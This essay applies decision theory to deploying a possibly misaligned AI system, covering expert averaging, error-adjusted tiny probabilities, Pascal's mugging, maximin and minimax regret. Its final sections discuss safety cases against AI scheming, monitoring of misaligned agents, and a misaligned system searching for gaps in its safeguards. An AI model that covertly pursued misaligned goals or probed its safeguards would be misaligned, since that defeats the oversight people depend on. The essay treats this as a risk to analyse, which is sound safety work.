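| Geometric mean of probabilities | 0.00045 | 95.5 | 79.9 | D |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0005 | 95.0 | 79.9 | D |

The advisers and the payoffs are the same in every row, so the method of averaging alone decides whether the developer uses heavy safeguards.

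The same thing happens with real estimates. For *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates surveyed 42 readers of online forums about AI risk. They gave a probability for each of six steps, adapted from Carlsmith's, that lead from the invention of artificial general intelligence to a catastrophe in which people lose control of it. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%. Bates then constructed 5,000 artificial forecasts, each by drawing one person's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six. The geometric mean of the odds in these forecasts corresponded to a risk of only 1.6%.

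Bates attributes the drop to multiplying the probabilities. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% give 1.3%, and even an answer of 100% on the last step leaves the product at 1.3%. Low answers therefore affect the result more than high ones. About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, while around 5% of them were at 50% or more.

Readers who commented on the essay objected to the final averaging. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%, six times the headline figure of 1.6%. One commenter pointed out that 7.6% of the forecasts put the risk above 35%. If each forecast describes a world we might live in, those worlds alone contribute at least 2.7% (0.076 × 0.35) to the overall risk, which is more than the entire headline figure. This objection is correct. If the forecasts are possible worlds with known chances, the rules of probability require the arithmetic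 mean.

Bates conceded in reply that there might be no principled reason to prefer the geometric mean, and said that the spread of the forecasts mattered more than any average. The 1.6% estimate was also sensitive to outlying answers, rising to about 7% when Bates reran the analysis without them. Others doubted the six-step structure, since a model in which many things must all go wrong tends to produce low estimates.

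The point about spread still holds despite these objections. Bates compared it to buying a house with a 10% yearly risk of an electrical fire, then learning that the risk is 50% if a certain bad electrician wired the house and 1% otherwise. The sensible response is to find out who did the wiring. Suppose the developer thinks each adviser is equally likely to be right. Choosing S now has an expected value of 66. If the developer could first learn which adviser was right, they would choose D in one case and S in the other, for an average of 76. An investigation would therefore be worth up to 10 units, even though it would only settle p and not whether the system is misaligned.

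Which average is better depends on why the estimates differ. The geometric mean of the odds makes sense when each forecaster has weighed the evidence and the developer wants to summarise their judgments. It was more accurate than the arithmetic mean on about 850 questions that the Metaculus community had forecast. If everyone agrees how strongly a passed test counts against misalignment, the geometric mean also gives the same answer whether the developer pools the estimates before or after the test. To get the same answer with the arithmetic mean, the developer must also give more weight to whichever forecaster better predicted the result.

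The arithmetic mean is right when exactly one estimate is correct and nobody knows which. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of a listener who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. The listener gives each expert a 50% chance of being right, so the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, 5.5%. The geometric mean of the odds would give about 3.2%.

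The developer's case looks more like this one. The two advisers have different theories of how AI systems behave, and a compromise between the theories is less plausible than either. If each adviser has an even chance of being right, the expected value of D is the average of 99.99 and −1,920, or about −910, which is the same as its value at the arithmetic mean of p.

The geometric mean is also very sensitive to the number that is hardest to check. If the optimist said one in a billion instead of one in a million, the geometric mean would fall from 0.00045 to 0.000014, while the arithmetic mean would stay at 0.1. The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because one alarmed adviser can decide the outcome. Under it, the developer should choose S if the pessimist has more than about a 1% chance of being right, whereas under a weighted geometric mean the pessimist would need more than about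 60% of the weight.

### When the argument for a tiny probability may be wrong

An optimist who objects to averaging their estimate with a pessimist's should still allow for mistakes in their own reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes the report's argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, that chance is a million times larger than the reported risk.

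Their correction uses an ordinary rule of probability:

probability of the event = (probability if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (probability if the argument is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose the optimist is 99% confident in the argument for one in a million, and would put p at 1% if the argument turned out to be wrong. Then

p = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

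or about one in 10,000. The estimate has risen a hundredfold. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake, so it would barely change if the original argument had given one in a billion.

It is not excessive to assume a 1% chance that an argument contains an error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received the same scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get roughly 1–2% of doses wrong, even though mistakes can kill. An argument can also fail because its background theory is false or its model leaves something out. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected the reactions of one form of lithium.

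One example is the safety assessment of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of it. An influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year, partly because natural cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars we can see. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the calculated risk.

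After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the argument. Nobody could be alive to observe the Earth's destruction, so the Earth's survival was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Their corrected analysis gave an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year. Later work therefore supported the first report's reassuring conclusion, but the report's argument had not justified the confidence it expressed.

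Ord and colleagues anticipate the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. They reply that when the stated risk is already tiny, almost any other value is higher. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so applying the correction would rule out every action, even dropping a pencil. But nobody knows of a mechanism by which a dropped pencil could destroy the world, and holding on to it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel. Where a mechanism is plausible, having several independent arguments for safety can make it less likely that all of them are wrong.

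For the developer, one in 10,000 is still below the 0.2% threshold, so D remains the best choice. The correction changes the decision only if the optimist is less confident in the argument or thinks misalignment is more likely when the argument fails. At 99% confidence, S becomes the better choice if the probability of misalignment given a failed argument exceeds about 20%. At 90% confidence, that figure drops to about 2%. Ord and colleagues admit that the probability of disaster after an argument has failed is the hardest number to estimate. The correction therefore shows that a bare "one in a million" is not credible, but it doesn't determine how much higher p should be.

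### Tiny probabilities of enormous losses

The examples so far keep the loss at 10,000 units. If the loss can grow without limit, expected value produces strange results. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger persuades the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising a reward so large that even a minuscule chance of getting it outweighs the money. "Pascal's mugging" now refers to any case in which a far-fetched claim is persuasive only because the stakes it describes are enormous. Critics call a rule fanatical if it allows this.

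With realistic numbers, expected value can easily justify drastic action against very unlikely risks. Phillips-Robins reports that the judge Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at no less than $600 trillion. At that cost, preventing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction is worth $600 million, and many estimates of the cost are far higher. A regulator who followed such figures mechanically might have banned particle accelerators.

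Fanaticism is hard to reject outright. A policy with a 99.999% chance of saving a million lives is clearly better than one that is certain to save a single life. A third policy that lowers the chance by another thousandth of a percent of its current value, but would save vastly more people, is clearly better still. After about 1.4 million such steps, the chance of success is below one in a million. Someone who rejects the last policy has to say which step was a mistake, even though each one seemed an improvement.

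One reply is to limit how bad an outcome can be, which also limits how low the developer's threshold between D and S can fall. If no outcome can be worse than −1 million units, the threshold cannot fall below about one in 50,000. With a limit of −1 billion, it could fall to one in 50 million, and the optimist would then have to choose S. One argument for a limit is that people accept small risks of death for ordinary benefits and do not treat their own deaths as infinitely bad. Human extinction is a natural choice for the worst outcome, but people disagree about how bad it would be.

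The economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in the analysis of climate change. As Phillips-Robins explains, scientists estimated a 5% chance that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by more than five degrees. If the probabilities follow a bell curve, almost all of that 5% lies just above five degrees. If the curve has a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes become rarer only slowly, the chance of more than ten degrees could exceed 1%. Weitzman's "dismal theorem" shows that, under common assumptions about risk and the value of consumption, a sufficiently fat tail makes the expected loss infinite. Maximizing expected value would then require society to give up almost everything it has to avoid the risk.

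A simple series shows how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1-in-5 chance of losing 10 units, a 1-in-25 chance of losing 100, a 1-in-125 chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each loss is ten times the last but only five times less likely, so multiplying each loss by its probability gives 2, 4, 8, 16, ..., a series with an infinite sum. Capping losses at a million units makes the expected loss about 142, while capping them at a billion makes it about 1,150. Any cap makes the expected loss finite, but the result depends on the cap chosen.

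The developer's table has only two states, so its expected values are always finite. But the loss of 10,000 is an average, and if the outcomes behind it have a fat tail, that average may depend mostly on a few extreme cases that nobody can estimate, even if everyone agrees on p.

Another reply is to treat very small probabilities as zero. This is simple, and courts have sometimes allowed American agencies to do it, but any cut-off is arbitrary, and people can evade it by dividing a risk into parts. A company that ignored every risk below one in 50,000 could release 1,000 systems, each with a one-in-100,000 chance of disaster, and so ignore a total risk of about 1%.

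Phillips-Robins prefers to question the probability itself. The more extravagant a claim, the more likely it is that whoever made it is mistaken or lying, so its probability should fall as the promised stakes rise. If it falls fast enough, a larger promise has a lower expected value than a smaller one, and the mugger gets nothing. Allowing for error lowers the probability of the mugger's reward and raises the optimist's estimate of p for the same reason, which is that an extreme number deserves less trust than the person offering it suggests.

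The philosopher Huw Price (2024) denies that AI risk resembles Pascal's mugging. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, he argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He accepts that this principle could lead to absurd results with minuscule probabilities, but replies that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are "very far from tiny". He cites a survey of people who work on long-term AI risk, which asked about AI catastrophe in general rather than a single system. His reply is therefore strong for an adviser who puts p at 20%, but it won't persuade one who puts it at one in a million.

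With the payoffs in the table, that adviser need not fear fanaticism, because deploying with ordinary safeguards has the highest expected value. Heavy safeguards would have the highest expected value only if the loss exceeded about 20 million units, or 200,000 times the whole benefit of deployment. Even then, the adviser would give up 20 of the 100 units of benefit, whereas the mugger can demand everything Pascal owns.

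Price also gives a reason to distrust official figures of this size. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the inquiry, found that engineers at the agency put the risk at about 1 in 100. With the developer's payoffs, expected value would recommend ordinary safeguards at the managers' figure and heavy ones at the engineers'.

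## When is maximin defensible, and where does it fail?

A developer who uses maximin would withhold the system at either the NASA managers' figure or the engineers', and so does not have to decide who is right. But the developer would also withhold it if the probability of disaster were one in a trillion, which is why few decision theorists accept maximin as a general rule. Its defenders have instead tried to identify when ignoring probabilities is reasonable.

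### From Wald to Rawls

The statistician Abraham Wald gave maximin its place in modern decision theory, notably in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). Wald studied choices made after seeing some data. As Manski explains, Wald compared plans that assign an action to every possible result. In each state of nature, a plan has an average payoff across repeated samples, and maximin picks the plan whose lowest average is highest. This calculation uses the probability of each result in a given state, but not the probability of the state itself.

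Suppose the developer has the stronger test from earlier, which 99% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones pass. One plan is to deploy with heavy safeguards if the system passes and withhold it if it fails. The average payoff of this plan is 79.2 if the system is aligned (0.99 × 80) and −6 if it is misaligned (0.10 × −60). Always withholding yields zero in both states, so maximin still recommends it. Any plan that sometimes releases a misaligned system has a negative average payoff when the system is misaligned. A test is therefore useful to a developer who follows maximin only if no misaligned system could pass it.

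In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist Harsanyi (1975) writes that maximin and its variants were popular from the mid-1940s to the mid-1950s. Theorists then realised that these rules often lead to decisions nobody would accept, and expected value became the dominant approach.

The philosopher John Rawls revived maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents, wealth or position. He argued that they would choose cautiously and judge institutions by how the worst-off fare. Rawls (1974) warned in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* that maximin as a standard of fairness and maximin as a rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things". The developer's problem concerns only the rule for choice, because its worst case is a possible state of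 the world, not a group of people.

### A rule for special circumstances

Rawls called maximin an "unusual rule" and did not recommend it for decisions in general. He named three features of a situation that make it plausible, which the legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes and discusses:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
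- The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The case for maximin is strongest when all three hold to a high degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a rule for regulators, the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. Where all three hold, regulators should take precautions against the worst case. In his example, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who knows nothing about the odds has good reason to take B, since an extra $50 is not worth the possibility of being shot. Sunstein points out that A might be better if the $100 were 99.99999% certain, so the example depends on not knowing the odds.

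Gardiner adds that the threats must be credible, so that policy isn't based on far-fetched disasters. But as Sunstein notes, dismissing a threat as unrealistic is already a judgment about its probability. The developer's optimistic adviser could call misalignment unrealistic and the pessimist would disagree, so their dispute over p would become a dispute over whether maximin applies.

Gardiner considers climate change a good fit for his rule. The climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, is manageable for the world economy. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, accepts that this version avoids the contradictions of stronger precautionary principles, which can forbid both an action and its alternative. He objects that it covers far fewer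 cases than advocates of precaution usually have in mind.

### Does the AI case meet Rawls's conditions?

Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments suggest that AI meets maximin's condition on probabilities, since they found no sound basis for any particular estimate of extinction risk. But unreliable estimates can still rule out some probabilities. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, in which people can say nothing about a probability, from bounded uncertainty, in which they know only that it lies within some range. When uncertainty is bounded, a break-even calculation may settle the choice.

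The advisers' whole range for p lies below the break-even point between heavy safeguards (S) and withholding (W), so anyone who trusts the range can choose between those two without maximin. Only the choice between ordinary safeguards (D) and S remains uncertain.

Whether the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes also depends on the comparison. The possible loss of 10,000 under D is a hundred times the benefit of deployment. The possible loss of 60 under S is bad but hardly unacceptable to a developer, since it is smaller than the 80 units that S would bring if the system is aligned.

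The condition on gains is the hardest for AI to meet. Maximin guarantees the developer a payoff of zero, and a developer who cared little about gaining 80 or 100 units more would have had no reason to build the system. Sunstein likewise argues that eliminating the worst cases of AI in general would also eliminate "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more".

How much anyone gives up depends on the precaution. A permanent ban would sacrifice every benefit the technology could bring, while a delay of a few months for further tests might sacrifice little. Sunstein cites guidance to American regulators, in effect until 2023, that suggested deferring a decision when data were lacking but warned that delay has downsides too. The same lack of data makes those downsides hard to estimate.

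Rawls's conditions therefore support S over D much better than they support W over S. Choosing S instead of D gives up 20 units to avoid a possible loss of 10,000, and nobody can say whether the probability of that loss is above or below the threshold. Choosing W instead of S gives up 80 units to avoid a possible loss of 60. Strict maximin recommends W, but a developer who used maximin only where Rawls's conditions hold would reject D and then need some other way to choose between S and W.

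### Harsanyi's objection and the reply

In Harsanyi's main example, a New Yorker must choose between a tedious, badly paid job at home and an excellent job in Chicago, but would have to fly there to take the Chicago job. The worst outcome of staying is a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker should take the poor job, no matter how safe flying is or how much better the Chicago job would be.

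His underlying complaint is that maximin violates a requirement of continuity, much like the last of Savage's conditions.

Rawls recognised a similar problem with the size of the payoffs. Suppose one option pays either nothing or a million dollars, and a second pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar. Maximin requires choosing the second, because its worst payoff is a millionth of a dollar higher. Rawls agreed that this would be irrational, but replied that such choices do not arise in the design of real institutions.

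These examples no longer apply if maximin is used only under Rawls's conditions. People have good records of how often planes crash, and the New Yorker cares a great deal about getting a better job. Someone choosing between a dollar and a million dollars couldn't claim to care little about the gains either.

Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives reasonable answers, but he argues that it does so only when the option it recommends has the highest expected value or close to it. When the two rules differ substantially, he thinks expected value is always right. Choosing S over D meets his condition for maximin, because expected value also favours S above the 0.2% threshold, and below it the expected value of S is at most 20 units lower than that of D.

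If Harsanyi is right, the restricted rule is only a convenient approximation to expected value. It could still be useful because it lets a developer justify S over D without first agreeing on p. Harsanyi recommends maximin as an approximation in studies of taxation, where it saves economists from comparing different people's well-being in detail.

When Rawls defended maximin as a standard of fairness, he called it "a macro not a micro principle", meant for the institutions of a whole society and not for a doctor who has two patients and enough medicine for one. Harsanyi replied that his counterexamples to maximin, such as the doctor's choice, did not depend on scale, since a health service can face the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients. His reply also counts against favouring maximin for AI simply because the stakes are global. Large stakes make the worst outcome harder to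 accept, but they do not make the probabilities less reliable or reduce the benefits that maximin gives up.

Another common objection is that only someone with infinite risk aversion, who would refuse any gain that came with a slightly worse minimum, would follow maximin. Sunstein thinks this is mistaken under pure uncertainty, because the objection applies to a person who refuses a gamble despite knowing that disaster is very unlikely, and someone under pure uncertainty does not know this. He concedes that the objection can succeed when the probability of disaster is known to fall within a range and every value in that range is small.

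Sunstein also rejects Friedman's view that people's choices reveal a probability for everything. An observer could infer probabilities from the choices Sunstein's two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but this doesn't show that the dogs know the odds. But he concedes that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that regulators can usually give at least a range of probabilities.

A worst-case approach can still use probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends risk avoidance, the idea that people should give extra weight to worse outcomes even when they know the odds. The paper argues that risk avoidance supports precaution better than a dislike of unknown probabilities does. For example, a developer might treat misalignment as ten times likelier than it is. The developer would then switch from D to S at about 0.02% and from S to W at 5.7%, so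 the pessimistic adviser would withhold the system and the optimistic one would still deploy it with ordinary safeguards.

### What is the worst case worth?

Restricting maximin leads to another difficulty, which Sunstein calls triviality. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for a dollar, they should pay it, and they don't need a theory to know that. Serious policy disputes arise because removing the danger requires large sacrifices. A government that applied maximin to every pandemic risk might have to keep people at home indefinitely.

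Sunstein therefore drops the requirement that people care little about the gains. He asks how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Regulators can often answer both questions roughly, even without probabilities. In one of his examples, allowing a new technology would bring net benefits of $2 billion a year at best and a net loss of $10 million at worst, compared with a ban. Under maximin, regulators would ban the technology. Sunstein thinks they might reasonably allow it if society can easily absorb a loss of $10 million.

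Sunstein also sees a place for the opposite rule, maximax, which picks the option whose best outcome is best. It makes sense when two options have similar worst cases but one has a far better best case. His earlier article *Maximin* (2020) calls unlikely but enormous gains "miracles" and treats them as the mirror image of worst cases.

The cost of maximin also grows with the number of dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potential catastrophes of unknown probability, and an equal number of lesser but still severe hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spends whatever is necessary to remove even one of the potential catastrophes, it may have nothing left to prevent a severe harm that is almost certain to happen.

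In the 2020 article, Sunstein called maximin "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, because it is more likely to reduce well-being than to increase it. When a disaster is fairly probable, or improbable but extremely bad, he wrote, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating it. He allowed that maximin may make sense when the probabilities have fat tails or when nobody can assign them. Even then, he was cautious about precautions that are very expensive or sacrifice very large gains.

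His 2024 paper is more favourable to precaution in its conclusion. He concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option's worst case is much worse than the other's, their gains do not differ hugely, and the safer option does not bring very large losses. He considers strong protective measures reasonable, even at the risk of taking too many, if catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting for more information would be imprudent. His anti-catastrophe principle, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, would call for elaborate steps against potentially horrific risks. He suggests that a limited aversion to catastrophic losses might support modest versions of it.

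These tests favour S over D but give little support for choosing W over S. The worst cases of D and S differ by 9,940 units and their best cases by only 20. For S and W, the worst cases differ by 60 units and the best cases by 80.

Sunstein also mentions experiments in which people chose principles for distributing income. Most preferred to maximise the average while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. The developer could do something similar by excluding any option that might lose more than 100 units and picking the highest expected value among the rest. That excludes D, and both advisers would then choose S. But the 100-unit limit needs a justification, because a limit of 50 units would also exclude S.

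### Applying maximin to AI regulation

*Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article by the law professor Tokson (2024), argues that AI is a prime example of a technology for which regulators should use maximin. In reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, Tokson points out that governments already regulate risks they cannot quantify precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. When a new technology creates a nontrivial risk of catastrophe, he thinks policymakers should guard against the worst case instead of waiting for better estimates.

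He relies on a survey in which he reports that most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something equivalent. He also argues that such estimates can be based on evidence. Forecasters can look at the narrow tasks in which AI already surpasses people, at systems that have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and at the species that humans and invasive animals have driven to extinction. They can then multiply the probabilities of the separate steps toward catastrophe, as Carlsmith did.

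This defence of the estimates weakens the case for maximin, which is most plausible when nobody can estimate the probabilities. If policymakers can trust a figure near 10%, they can use expected value. Using that figure for p, heavy safeguards already have the higher expected value by a wide margin, although the survey concerned AI as a whole and not a single system. Tokson also allows that regulation might be unjustified if policymakers judge that the benefits it would impede outweigh the harms, a comparison that would be irrelevant under strict maximin.

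The regulation he supports is also much milder than maximin might require. He praises SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. Supporting that bill resembles choosing S over D, and the case for that choice is strong. His article gives much less support to withholding such models altogether.

### How the answer depends on the worst case

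Maximin depends entirely on how the decision maker describes the worst outcome of each option. The developer's table assigns zero to withholding the system (W), which ignores what other developers might do. Suppose a less careful rival would release an equivalent system with ordinary safeguards if the developer held back. If the system is misaligned, W would then lead to the same loss of 10,000 as D.

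The result changes again if the rival would release its system whatever the developer does. In the table below, the two systems are either both aligned or both misaligned, and their losses are added together.

| What the rival does | Worst payoff of D | Worst payoff of S | Worst payoff of W | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases nothing | −10,000 | −60 | 0 | W |
| Releases only if the developer withholds | −10,000 | −60 | −10,000 | S |
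| Releases in any case | −20,000 | −10,060 | −10,000 | W |

A developer who wants to deploy therefore has an incentive to believe that doing so would forestall a rival. The belief may be true, but maximin ignores how likely it is. Even a remote possibility that withholding would let the rival deploy gives W a worst payoff of −10,000.

The worst payoff of S is just as open to dispute, because it is −60 only if heavy safeguards mostly work. If the developer counts complete failure of the safeguards as a possible state, the worst payoff of S becomes −10,000 as well. If a rival also steps in when the developer withholds, all three options have the same worst payoff, and maximin ranks them equally.

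People can also disagree about whether a missed benefit is a loss. The table gives W a payoff of zero if the system is aligned. If that system would have helped to cure a fatal disease, the patients could reasonably count that outcome as a loss of 100 units. W's worst payoff would then be lower than S's.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret counts every missed benefit as a loss. The regret of an option in a given state is the difference between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state:

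regret(a, i) = (highest payoff of any option in state i) − v(a, i)

The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest. If the system is aligned, the best available payoff is 100, from D. If it is misaligned, the best is 0, from W.

| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: deploy, ordinary safeguards | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| S: deploy, heavy safeguards | 20 | 60 | 60 |
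| W: withhold | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Minimax regret picks S where maximin picks W, and it also picks S in all three versions of the rival's behaviour. If the rival releases a misaligned system regardless of what the developer chooses, the damage from that system is the same under every choice, so it cancels out of every regret.

Unlike maximin, minimax regret can also give the developer a reason to test the system. The developer could run the stronger test, deploy with heavy safeguards if the system passes, and withhold it if it fails. This plan has a regret of 20.8 if the system is aligned (100 − 79.2) and 6 if it is misaligned, so the largest regret falls from 60 to 20.8.

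Manski shows that minimax regret can favour dividing a decision. A health planner who does not know which of two treatments is better can give some patients one and the rest the other, which limits the damage from either mistake. The developer could similarly offer the system, with heavy safeguards, to a share x of its intended users. If benefits and losses both grow in proportion to x, the regret is 100 − 80x if the system is aligned and 60x if it is misaligned. Setting x at about 71% makes the two equal and lowers the largest regret from 60 to about 43. The argument is weaker for catastrophic failures, because one careless user might be enough for a misaligned system to cause most of the damage.

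Minimax regret still does not use p. It rules out D even if the chance of misalignment is one in a trillion, so Harsanyi's objection about remote possibilities applies to it too. Its choice also depends on the payoffs. If a misaligned system could do 600 units of damage despite heavy safeguards, S would have a maximum regret of 600 and the rule would select W.

The standard objection is that adding an option nobody would choose can change which of the other options the rule picks. Suppose the developer could also withhold the system and issue a public alarm (A), urging other companies to recall similar systems. The alarm prevents 50 units of harm elsewhere if the system is misaligned, but causes a loss of 500 units if it is aligned. The best available payoff in the misaligned state rises from 0 to 50, so every other option's regret in that state rises by 50.

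| Option | Regret if aligned | Regret if misaligned | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 10,050 | 10,050 |
| S | 20 | 110 | 110 |
| W | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| A: withhold and raise the alarm | 600 | 0 | 600 |

The rule now picks W instead of S, although the payoffs of both are unchanged and the developer does not raise the alarm. The ranking of S and W would stay the same under expected value and maximin.

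A defender can reply that the alarm reveals a real opportunity, which the developer might regret missing. But S and W both miss it by the same 50 units, so it gives no reason to prefer one to the other. A developer could settle the list of options before calculating regrets, but would then need a principled reason for leaving the alarm off.

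## Is assuming misalignment the same as applying maximin?

Assuming misalignment differs from applying maximin. An assessor who assumes misalignment treats the system's goals as harmful, but still has to estimate what the system can do, what it has access to and how well the safeguards work. An assessor who applies maximin considers the worst outcome over all four variables at once. The two approaches lead to the same choice in the developer's original table, but to different choices after a small change in the payoffs.

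### One variable or all of them

In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) define scheming as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They express the risk from a scheming system as a product of three probabilities.

risk = P(system can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(unacceptable outcome, if it schemes)

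Assuming misalignment sets the middle probability to 1. If there is a 50% chance that the system can scheme, and a one-in-1,000 chance that a scheming system would cause an unacceptable outcome, the risk is at most one in 2,000, whatever the middle probability is. Balesni and colleagues thought that a safety case could not yet rely mainly on this probability being low, because researchers did not agree on how to make a strong argument for alignment, or whether it was possible.

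In the developer's table, stipulation means setting p to 1. The developer ignores the "aligned" column and picks the option with the highest payoff in the "misaligned" one:

stipulation: pick the option with the highest v(a, misaligned)

maximin: pick the option with the highest worst(a), the lower of its two payoffs

Assuming misalignment and applying maximin must agree if no option does better under misalignment than under alignment, because the misaligned column then contains every option's worst payoff. The original table meets this condition, since deploying with ordinary safeguards (D) and deploying with heavy safeguards (S) both do worse if the system is misaligned, and withholding it (W) yields zero either way. Both methods therefore compare −10,000 for D, −60 for S and 0 for W, and pick W.

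Assuming misalignment in this way is a special case of expected value, with the probability of misalignment, p, set to 1. The payoffs in the misaligned column are still averages over what a misaligned system might do.

### Where the choices differ

Suppose again that an aligned system would help cure a fatal disease, and that the developer counts the deaths from withholding it as a loss of 200 units.

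| Option | Payoff if aligned | Payoff if misaligned | Worst payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: deploy, ordinary safeguards | 100 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| S: deploy, heavy safeguards | 80 | −60 | −60 |
| W: withhold | −200 | 0 | −200 |

Maximin now picks S, because its worst payoff is −60, compared with −200 for W. Stipulation still picks W, because the cure appears only in the column the developer has decided to ignore. Expected value favours W over S only if p is above about 82%. Even the pessimistic adviser, who puts p at 0.2, should prefer S, which has an expected value of 52, compared with −160 for W.

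The maximin choice depends on counting the missing cure as a loss from withholding. If a developer counted the cure as a gain from deploying instead, the aligned column would contain 300, 280 and 0, and the maximin choice would again be W. The choices under expected value and stipulation would stay the same, because the gaps between the options within each column would not change.

Maximin can also be more cautious than assuming misalignment. Suppose better safeguards fail once in 1,000 times, with a loss of 10,000 units, and otherwise let even a misaligned system do work worth 20 units. If the system is misaligned, the average payoff of S is about 10 (0.999 × 20 − 0.001 × 10,000). With the original payoffs for W, a developer who assumes misalignment would choose S, because 10 is more than 0. But if safeguard failure is listed as a separate state, the worst payoff of S is −10,000, and a developer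 using maximin would choose W.

### A bound, a design target and a prediction

People use the assumption of misalignment in three ways, and it justifies different conclusions in each.

Assuming misalignment as a bound can make the dispute about p irrelevant. The risk from one system is p × c, where c is the probability of catastrophe if the system is misaligned. Since p cannot exceed 1, the risk cannot exceed c. If S is tolerable even when the system is misaligned, we can call it tolerable without estimating p. A developer who keeps to the earlier limit of a 100-unit loss could accept S on this basis, but not D. The bound doesn't show that S is the best option, since W also meets the limit in the original table and D has the highest expected value at the optimist's figure.

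A bound is only as reliable as the estimates of the other variables. In a published safety case (a structured argument supported by evidence) for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation, and that tests showed Gemini did not have both. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) credits this approach with avoiding "the harder problem of proving alignment directly", but finds serious gaps. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or established that it requires such stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 involved no stealth, yet it crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone.

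The CrowdStrike failure also shows that severe harm can occur without misalignment. The reviewers note that ordinary unreliability in an AI system could cause such harm. An assessor who has shown that a misaligned system would do little damage must still check what an aligned system could do by mistake.

Engineers can use the assumption of misalignment as a design target, which sets what their safeguards have to withstand. The essay *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* compares this with cryptography. Cryptographers design private communication as if an eavesdropper read every message. They do not believe this usually happens, but a method that works against an eavesdropper will also work when nobody is listening. If no such method exists, they learn that they must protect the messages in some other way.

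Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, apply this to a fictional company, RobotCorp, that wants an AI agent to write software for robots that work alongside people. Their safety case assumes that the agent is misaligned and relies on monitoring its code and on robots that can tolerate harmful code that gets through. They also borrow the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term "felicitous falsehood" for a simplification that is true enough for the decision at hand. An assumption of misalignment can be true enough for designing safeguards but still be a poor basis for choosing between S and W. If the system in the cure example is aligned, a developer who withholds it because of the assumption gives up 280 units compared with S.

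As a prediction, the assumption has no support, because assuming something provides no evidence for it. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains why people easily move from assuming misalignment to predicting it. A misaligned system may actively search for gaps in its safeguards, so it is reasonable to expect it to find even an obscure one. Training, by contrast, is not aimed at producing a misaligned system. If it has a 1% chance of producing one, that chance stays at 1% however dangerous the system would be. Worst-case reasoning is therefore much better suited to predicting what a misaligned system would do than to judging whether a system is misaligned.

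### What a failed bound leaves open

Suppose a misaligned system could do 600 units of damage despite the heavy safeguards, and the developer's limit is still 100, so the bound has failed. The developer now knows that S would be intolerable if the system were misaligned, but not whether to improve the safeguards, how much to spend on them, or whether to stop.

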